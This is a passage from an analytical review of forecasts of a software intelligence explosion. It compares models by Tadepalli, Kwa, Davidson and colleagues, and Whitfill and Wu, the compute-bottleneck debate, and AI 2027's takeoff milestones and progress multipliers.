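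Kwa and Tadepalli disagree for two reasons. First, Kwa expects slower automation. At Kwa's mid-range values, doubling software efficiency eventually removes about 22 percent of the remaining human work, compared with 58 percent at Tadepalli's main estimates. Second, Kwa credits compute with most of the progress, while Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute and credits research labor with all of it. Counting experiment compute as a research input raises the growth rate in the denominator from 0.86 to about 1.15, which lowers efficiency returns to 0.8 and rules out an explosion. Tadepalli's simulations include this case only as the upper end of a range.

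Recent experience weakens the most pessimistic view of compute limits. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that extra research labor from AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a compute shortage. Davidson still thinks a shortage could appear later and that an explosion "could go either way."

The choice of whose staff to count matters even more. Tadepalli uses growth at leading labs, but research and engineering staff across the sector have grown only about 23 percent a year. With that figure, efficiency returns would be about 4.4. Leading labs are probably the better guide to frontier research, but they also use ideas from outside, so the true growth rate of research labor may lie between the leading-lab and sector-wide rates.

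The evidence on task lengths is also limited. Tadepalli fits the Pareto distribution to just 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Including all tasks over one hour lowers the estimate of capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, as Kwa does, has about the same effect. The capability condition still holds with either change alone, but not with both.

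Errors in the time horizons may matter less, because the calculation uses only their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the other inputs stay at their main estimates, the doubling time could lengthen from 131 to about 450 days before capability returns fell to 1.

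It is less clear that growth will stay constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reexamined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may reflect models improving within this easier range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, which is closer to what Tadepalli assumes. But the longest tasks provide little evidence either way, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

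Figures from inside the labs are less favorable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's reports on their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect Tadepalli's estimate, but Naam found that the gap was growing. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. A few months of data cannot establish a trend, but if the gap keeps growing, capability returns are lower than Tadepalli estimates.

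Task length may also be the wrong way to tell which tasks AI can do. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests for AI. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. If the last human-only tasks are hard because they require judgment, AI could automate them much more slowly as horizons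 lengthen than the Pareto calculation implies.

Crowding researchers into the remaining human-only tasks may have limits. Tadepalli applies the parallel-labor penalty to research as a whole, but assumes that within a single task, ten times as many people do ten times as much. This is plausible while human-only tasks still make up a large part of research, but much less so if 1,000 people share a thousandth of the original work, especially if that work consists of a few decisions about which experiments to run. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project increases the time they spend communicating. If the same happens on the last human-only tasks, maximum research capacity will rise more slowly than the formula predicts, and people could remain the bottleneck even as AI takes over nearly everything else.

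## Human researchers as the starting point of a software intelligence explosion

Kwa's and Tadepalli's models always leave some research tasks to people. Two models from the research organization Forethought begin when no such tasks remain. In one of them, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson ask whether progress would then accelerate even if the stock of chips stopped growing. They call AI at this point ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) and define it as AI that can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company.

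A lab could run many copies of ASARA, because training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Alan Chan and colleagues estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. AI agents use roughly 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person up to a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

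This assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson consider a less favorable case, in which the first ASARA has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. They argue that this phase would soon pass because the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months.

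### The feedback loop

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, who write two papers a month. The third column of the table shows how long each doubling takes, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

| Papers needed for each doubling | Increase per doubling | Months taken | Result |
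|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 3 times | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress fizzles out |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2 times | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1.5 times | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Explosion |

In the last row, the doublings would add up to infinite progress after eight months if physical limits did not intervene.

The returns to software research, r, must exceed 1 for an explosion, as must Tadepalli's efficiency returns. In the toy example, r is about 0.6 in the first row, 1 in the second and 1.7 in the third.

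The same condition follows from the growth equation, dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β). When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort R is proportional to software efficiency A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

Even if software progress eventually fizzles, it could be fast at first. If software doubles in the first month after ASARA arrives and r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware combined.

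### Human research as the measuring rod

Nobody has data on research by ASARA, so Eth and Davidson estimate r from years when people did the research. As in Tadepalli's calculation, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. If efficiency doubles every nine months, r is 2 when the number of researchers doubles every 18 months and 1 when it doubles every nine months. The predicted feedback loop is therefore weaker if sustaining past progress took more hiring.

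Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson argue that these figures leave out gains from new capabilities and from improvements made after initial training. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

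The answer depends on how one counts researchers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used published papers to measure research effort and obtained central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI, with the highest for language models.

They also used data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year and spending on compute at 1.3, while training efficiency across the field grew at 1.1. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone gives an r of 1.3. Including compute, with a weight of two-thirds, lowers r to slightly less than 1. Cunningham and colleagues get an r of 1 because they estimate that both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year.

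Counting papers misses the work of people who train models without publishing, and counting OpenAI's staff leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than research at the labs, so including it would raise r.

Davidson and Tom Houlden published a follow-up for Forethought in August 2025 that starts from the image recognition estimate and adjusts it step by step.

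| Adjustment | r after adjustment |
|---|---|
| Image recognition estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Techniques such as fine-tuning improve AI after its initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| The easier improvements run out before ASARA arrives | 1.2 |

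The final value is close to the original, but only because large adjustments cancel out. Most of them rest partly on judgment, and roughly doubling any one of the last three would have left r below 1. Davidson and Houlden therefore allow r to range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress will accelerate after ASARA arrives.

### From 900 times the labor to three years in one

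Davidson and Houlden start their simulation at ASARA, which they define as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI workers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This raises research labor 900-fold.

Progress speeds up much less than research labor increases. Davidson and Houlden set the parallel-labor penalty λ at 0.6 and credit experiment compute with half of software progress, so the exponent on parallel labor, p, is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Thirty times as many workers therefore make progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast avoids the parallel-labor penalty and contributes a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. The combined speed-up is about 15-fold. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10-fold to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median of 8-fold, partly because earlier AI will already have made some of the easier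 improvements.

Davidson and Houlden also estimate how far software can improve. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, while training ASARA might take 10^28. Software could therefore become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, and better data and algorithms could make it more efficient still. They put the total possible improvement at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates, but describe this as guesswork. As software approaches the limit, r falls steadily to zero.

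The median assumptions are simple enough to work through by hand. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up brings the first doubling down to 11.4 days. To get the length of the next doubling, they multiply by

2^(p(1/r − 1))

With p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, this factor is 0.966, and the second doubling takes 11.0 days. The median distance to the limit is 11 years, or 44 doublings at four a year, so r falls by 1.2/44, or about 0.027, with each doubling. With r = 1.17, the next factor is 0.970, and the third doubling takes 10.7 days.

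| Doubling | r at its start | Length in days | Days since ASARA at its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 11 |
| 2nd | 1.17 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 3rd | 1.15 | 10.7 | 33 |
| 9th | 0.98 | 9.8 | 93 |
| 16th | 0.79 | 11.6 | 167 |
| 26th | 0.52 | 34.0 | 365 |

Software doubles 26 times in the first year, which equals 6.5 years of software progress at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so this amounts to a little over three years of total AI progress.

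With these numbers, the loop barely accelerates, and the doubling time falls only from 11.4 to 9.8 days before rising again. The loop mainly delays the slowdown from diminishing returns. If the AI workforce stayed at its initial size, software would double only about 11 times in the year.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from their ranges. They estimate the following probabilities.

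| Total AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Chan and colleagues calculate a much sharper acceleration from a similar value of r. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and r = 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the research staff more than doubles the speed of progress, the opposite of a parallel-labor penalty. With the same r and Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3, each doubling would take 94 percent as long as the last.

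Training time could also slow progress, since some training runs last three months or more. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which labs use some of their software gains to shorten training as progress speeds up. The probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points.

### What remains of human labor

Davidson and Houlden make research labor proportional to the level of software. Their simulation has no term for human staff, so the number of human researchers a lab employs after the simulation starts does not affect the forecast.

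Adding human researchers back would make almost no difference. At a lab that employs 1,000 of them, ASARA would do the work of 900,000 researchers. If the 1,000 humans still contributed as much as before, losing them all would slow progress by about 0.03 percent.

The forecast depends on past human research. Davidson and Houlden define ASARA in units of the average human researcher. The initial speed-up is measured against the pace that human researchers achieved, and the past growth of the human workforce determines r. Research also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers r over time, so Eth and Davidson think an explosion is more likely if ASARA arrives soon.

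Davidson and Houlden also assume that labs never pause for people to understand new developments, check that AI is safe or assess legal risks. This assumption matters more than the omission of human headcount. A one-week human review after each doubling would lengthen an 11-day doubling to 18 days, and people would again limit the pace of progress.

### Whether returns on human research apply to AI

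Estimating r from human research assumes that doubling the AI workforce has the same effect as doubling the human one. Cunningham and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They combine human researchers, AI workers and experiment compute into a single measure of research effort, so that they can use data on human inputs to predict the effect of AI inputs.

Ho and Whitfill share Trammell's doubt that the growth equation holds for an enormous AI workforce, since economists developed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. They also point out that most models treat a gain in AI intelligence as an increase in the number of AI researchers, although nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain is worth. The true returns could therefore be higher or lower than the estimates.

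Eth and Davidson expect AI workers to lose less productivity than people do when working in parallel, because copies can share memories and coordinate more easily. Davidson and Houlden compare the value of smarter AI with that of more AI. From small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, they estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth about as much as quadrupling the number of AI workers.

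They acknowledge that this conversion is speculative, and check it by calculating r without any gains in capability. The result is between 1 and 2, which they consider consistent with their main estimate. But the check leaves out the last three adjustments they made to that estimate. Applying only the compute and hardware adjustments would lower the result to between 0.4 and 0.8. By their own numbers, an explosion therefore probably requires gains in capability to be worth a great deal of extra labor.

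Better evidence would have to come from AI labor. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give research teams random amounts of labor and compute, using AI workers instead of people to reduce the cost. This experiment could also help show whether a shortage of compute would stop the feedback loop, as Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute suggests.

### The missing gradual phase

ASARA will probably arrive gradually. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that if ASARA makes software progress 30 times as fast, earlier AI may already have made progress ten times as fast and used up many of the easier improvements. Their main simulation would then overstate the size of the explosion.

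In response, Davidson and Houlden simulated a gradual transition, in which AI's boost to software progress starts at 10 percent and grows to full size over five years. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year is 59 percent, about the same as before. The chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises from 17 to 32 percent. They attribute the increase to more favorable assumptions. This version starts earlier, when more of the easy improvements remain, so they raise the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance to the limit from 11 to 14 years.

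This answers only part of the objection, because the boost follows a fixed schedule regardless of which tasks AI can do. The simulation therefore cannot represent a case where a few human-only tasks hold up research for years. Eth and Davidson expect people to concentrate on such tasks, as happens in Tadepalli's model.

Cunningham and colleagues study the loop while people are still part of it. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Productivity gains reported since the launch of coding agents imply about 9 percent per point, and the figure appears to be rising. Acceleration could therefore become self-sustaining before AI can do all the research, and growth in the human workforce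 would still affect its speed.

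## Whether more research labor helps when computing power is fixed

Davidson and Houlden credit experiment compute with half of software progress, but they set the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and compute at 1. Enough AI workers can then produce any speed of progress on a fixed stock of chips. The main objection to forecasts like theirs is that σ is really below 1. The argument has four premises:

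1. Researchers cannot tell by thinking alone which ideas work, so they have to run experiments.
2. Experiments need computing power, and a lab cannot add much of it in the short run.
3. Thinking and experiments are complements, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.
4. As the easier ideas run out, each further improvement takes more experiments.

If all four hold, extra researchers speed up progress only until the lab is using its chips as well as it can, and then progress slows.

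Experience at the labs supports the need for experiments. Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas help only at large scale. For example, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have achieved little.

### How low the ceiling could be

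In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson quantifies this argument before replying to it. He writes the exponent (σ−1)/σ in the research production function as ρ, which is negative when labor and compute are complements. As labor grows without limit, research effort approaches γ^(1/ρ) × K, where K is compute and γ is its weight. With equal weights (γ = 0.5) and one unit of compute, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), so progress can become at most 32 times as fast if ρ = −0.2 and twice as fast if ρ = −1.

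The table shows how many times faster research goes as labor grows and compute stays fixed.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

These figures again leave out the parallel-labor penalty.

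According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a maximum speedup of about 2 to 100 times. Epoch AI had made the objection using Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for US manufacturing, a σ of 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, the first thousandfold increase in labor makes research about five times as fast, and a further hundredfold increase raises that speed by only 14 percent.

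### What the labs' own spending implies

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on AI labs. Their data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek, and end in 2024. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

If a lab chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute, then

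ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of this line is σ. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the question is how strongly labs responded. Whitfill and Wu compare each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies do not affect the answer. They estimate a σ of 2.58. When wages rise 10 percent relative to the price of compute, labs use about 28 percent more compute per employee. Labor and compute would then be strong substitutes, with no ceiling.

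Whitfill and Wu then tried a different assumption. Researchers may need experiments close in size to the lab's largest training runs, and these grow more demanding as the models grow. The number of such experiments a lab can run is

E = xK/T

where T is training compute and x is the gain from extrapolating. If a run a thousandth of the full size reliably predicts the full-size result, x is 1,000. Suppose a lab's research compute and training compute both grow tenfold. By the original measure, the lab has ten times as much to experiment with. By the new one, it has no more than before.

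With this change, the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, the value at which research labor and computing power are perfect complements.

The answer reverses because, although chips got cheaper, training runs grew so quickly that a single frontier-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Over the same years, wages made up a shrinking share of labs' research spending. A lab that spends a growing share of its budget on something is substituting toward it if it is getting cheaper, but probably cannot do without it if it is getting more expensive.

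Whitfill and Wu also varied the data and methods.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but a σ of 0.89, unlike one above 1, implies a ceiling on research speed. The ceiling would be high, about 300 times the initial speed with equal weights on labor and compute. The estimate for 2020 onward has a standard error of 0.67, so it does not rule out a σ below 1 either.

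The data have other weaknesses. The head counts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The weakest number is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on the press report about OpenAI. Denain and Wu, by contrast, estimate that final training runs take the smaller share of compute.

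Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. A constant ratio also means that the number of frontier-size experiments never changes in the data, so Whitfill and Wu warn that this version "could be badly wrong". If the raw-compute version were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely.

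The condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, which is that the returns to software research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. If σ equals 1, the condition tightens to (1−γ)λ > β, because only the labor part of research effort grows. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of people could then set off an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

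### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson disputes that fixing the number of chips also fixes the amount of experimentation. Abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, design better ones and choose more carefully which to run. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Research effort then doubles regardless of the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again λ > β.

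This last reply fails if experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, because better algorithms also let labs train more capable models. Davidson answers that labs may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller runs. Whitfill and Wu leave out this possibility by holding x fixed. Davidson also argues that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, while algorithms kept improving.

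Choosing better experiments works like having more chips. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' research taste with that of human experts, expresses better taste as a multiplier on experiment compute. If this multiplier rises with general capability as quickly at frontier labs as it does in the test, fully automated research could sustain its own acceleration. This is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, since the test's tasks ran on a single chip with fast, reliable scoring, and frontier research is much larger in scale.

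Davidson also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply at all. The ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold in the settings they cover, but an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates of σ rise toward 1 over longer periods, as firms reorganize to use whatever is plentiful, and AI workers might reorganize a lab in days or weeks. Some improvements, such as better software tools built around an existing model, may need few large experiments.

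Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so the Forethought essay puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on his judgment and conversations with AI researchers, not on a measurement. His claim that the exact value within this range hardly matters until labor has grown about 100,000-fold seems too strong, because with 1,000 times the labor, progress is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

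The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a further argument against a strong compute bottleneck in the online discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labor grew by three or four at most. If the two were strong complements, labor should have become a severe bottleneck long ago, and labs should be spending a falling share of their budgets on compute. Davidson accepted this as a good reason to expect ρ above −0.2 for raw compute, but thought it weaker against the version of the bottleneck argument based on the number of frontier-size experiments, which has not grown in this way.

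Greenblatt also imagined a lab with OpenAI's chips whose employees are less able and think a tenth as fast. Such a lab would surely make much slower progress, and it would be odd if better researchers stopped helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the frontier-size version, though not a decisive one. Defenders of that version can reply that the slow lab would have more chips than it could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more. Davidson takes those requests and researchers' high salaries as evidence that neither labor nor compute alone limits progress today.

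### Newer evidence

No one has published a better estimate of σ since. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings "inconclusive." They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help show which input is scarcer now, but they would reveal little about σ because a doubling is too small a change.

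Davidson's 2026 estimate that AI labor has roughly doubled the pace of progress has the same weakness. Doubling the pace takes four times the labor at ρ = 0 and 5.2 times at ρ = −0.4, and nobody can measure research labor precisely enough to distinguish the two. If correct, the estimate rules out only the very lowest ceilings.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also calls the evidence mixed and says the open question is how large experiments must be to be useful. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, but they may learn little from such runs about what works in much larger models.

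Another compute problem, raised in Epoch AI's essay, is that some innovations save more compute the larger the training run. In experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, an older type of network called an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a modern transformer to perform equally well in small runs, and 26 times as much in runs 30 times larger. Much of the progress that seems to come from research may therefore have come from applying a few inventions at ever larger scale. If training compute stopped growing, extra researchers would achieve less than the historical record suggests.

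This weakens Davidson's argument from the past decade's progress, since growing training runs could have sustained that progress while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. But Gundlach and colleagues' largest efficiency gains are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude, and better training data may explain part of the progress instead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. That assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the paper's forecast is not evidence against one.

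The essay predicts strong compute bottlenecks but puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15 percent. Davidson, who doubts the bottleneck, put the chance of the same gain without new hardware at 10 to 40 percent, a range that includes the essay's estimate.

Trammell also proposes a separate ceiling on research done in parallel, which more chips would not remove. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each experiment.

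### What an extra researcher adds under a tight bottleneck

In a lab with 1,000 researchers, fixed experiment compute, equal weights and ρ = −0.4, hiring another 1,000 people speeds up research by 38 percent. If AI workers first raise the lab's research labor to the equivalent of 100,000 people, research becomes 3.9 times as fast, and the same 1,000 hires then speed it up by about 0.14 percent.

Part of this fall occurs because 1,000 people are now only 1 percent of the workforce, so even without a ceiling (ρ = 0) they would add only 0.5 percent. The compute bottleneck accounts for the rest, and it limits AI workers too. Doubling the workforce to 200,000 adds only 9 percent, whereas doubling experiment compute adds 80 percent. Human or AI researchers can still add a great deal by making experiments more informative, because learning twice as much from each one has the same effect as doubling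 experiment compute.

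## Human researchers as managers of AI workers: AI 2027 and other scenarios

If experiments are the scarce input to AI research, a lab gains most from researchers who choose them well. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, follows these researchers and their colleagues through takeoff at OpenBrain, a fictional American lab. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander made the text more readable. As AI takes over coding, OpenBrain's researchers become managers of AI teams, and by June 2027 most of them have nothing useful left to do.

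In *Takeoff Forecast*, the numerical forecast that accompanies the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate that getting from an AI that can do all of a lab's coding to superintelligence would take about a year, even if training compute stopped growing. If the AI coder arrives in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence is April 2028. In the story, superintelligence arrives four months earlier, in December 2027.

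### Dividing human years by a multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure takeoff by four milestones:

- A **superhuman coder** can do the coding work of the lab's best engineer.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** can do the whole job of the lab's best researcher.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is further above the best researcher than the best is above the lab's median researcher, by a factor of two on a logarithmic scale.
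- An **artificial superintelligence** has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

For the first three, the lab must also be able to run 30 times as many AI workers as it has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as the best person.

Each gap between milestones requires two estimates. The first is how many years the lab's human researchers would need to cross the gap without the new AI or additional staff or chips. The second is the progress multiplier, or how many times faster AI software progress runs with AI help than with human researchers alone. Dividing the first by the second gives the calendar time.

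For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people would need 19 years to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. The superhuman researcher makes progress 25 times as fast. If that speed stayed constant, the 19 years of work would take about nine months.

But AI keeps improving along the way, and the multiplier reaches 250 by the end of the step. If it rises evenly on a logarithmic scale as the work advances, it is about 79 at the halfway point. The first half of the work then takes 2.7 months and the second half less than one, so the whole step takes about three and a half months. In general, if H is the number of human-only years and the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂,

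calendar years = (H/m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

The table applies this formula to all three steps.

| Step to | Human-only years | Multiplier | Months at the starting multiplier | Months with a rising multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
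| Total | 118 | | 23.3 | 10.3 |

The full simulation gives medians close to those in the last column, though the first step is slightly shorter because the simulation includes a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The forecast for the whole takeoff is longer than 10.3 months because any of the steps could take far longer than its median. The 80 percent interval for the middle step alone runs from two weeks to 56 years.

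The division works only if both numbers refer to the same stretch of research. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explains that a tenfold multiplier makes progress ten times as fast as people alone would manage from the same point, not ten times as fast as it was years earlier, because the easier improvements are gone. AI 2027's separate forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive did not account for this difference and so overstated how much AI would speed up research.

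### Where the human-only years come from

Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask people about them. For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider several cases. If the superhuman coder lacks research skills only because nobody has built the right training tasks, humans might need about two years to build them. If those tasks also require much more compute, or if the missing skills require a scientific discovery, humans might need about five years. Combining these cases gives a median of four years if the coder is not already a superhuman researcher.

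The 19 years for the second step come from a rule about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a lab will have accumulated 10 years' worth of research, measured at the 2025 pace, when AI matches its median researcher, and that five more years' worth would bring AI to the level of a superhuman researcher. That raises the total from 10 to 15, or by a factor of 1.5. The next step is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so the total has to rise by a factor of 1.5 squared, from 15 to about 34, which is an increase of 19 years.

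This figure depends heavily on the five-year assumption. If people needed ten years to get from the median researcher to the superhuman one, the same rule would give 60 years for the next step. With the same multipliers, that step would take about 11 months instead of three and a half.

The rule also implies much higher returns to research than other forecasters expect. In the five-year case, each doubling of cumulative research yields roughly four doublings of the value of AI research labor. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this with Davidson's estimate of 1.2 for r, the returns to software research. They attribute the difference mainly to new capabilities. They think Davidson undervalues these by looking at how much less compute newer methods need to match old results. Older methods might never match today's results with any amount of compute.

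Human staff therefore serve mainly as a unit of measurement, as in Forethought's models. The human-only estimates hold the number of researchers fixed, while the multipliers compare AI-assisted progress with that of a human workforce that keeps growing at its earlier rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland ignore the possibility that automation might lead the lab to hire more slowly or fire people, because otherwise each change in staff would move the milestones. The forecast therefore doesn't estimate how many people OpenBrain would want to employ, which is described only in the story.

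### Where the multipliers come from

A superhuman coder might make coding about 100 times as fast, but Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that software progress would be only five times as fast. Experiments would still take time to run, and people would still have to discuss the results and decide what to do next.

The largest gain comes from concentrating compute. Today a lab divides its chips among many teams, partly because chips would sit idle while any one team wrote code. If coding takes almost no time, the lab can give all its chips to the most important project for a while. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller, less wasteful and more sophisticated experiments add further gains, but identical AI coders may share blind spots. Multiplying these factors gives 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5.

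The multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher starts from a lab where everyone works 30 times as fast. Each person then has only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of work. From small, informal surveys, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would cut progress per hour of work to about 22 percent of its usual rate, so the lab as a whole would go about seven times as fast. They then make three adjustments:

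| Change | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 times |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 times |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times |
| The workers lack diversity | 0.25 to 0.95 times |
| Combined | About 26 times |

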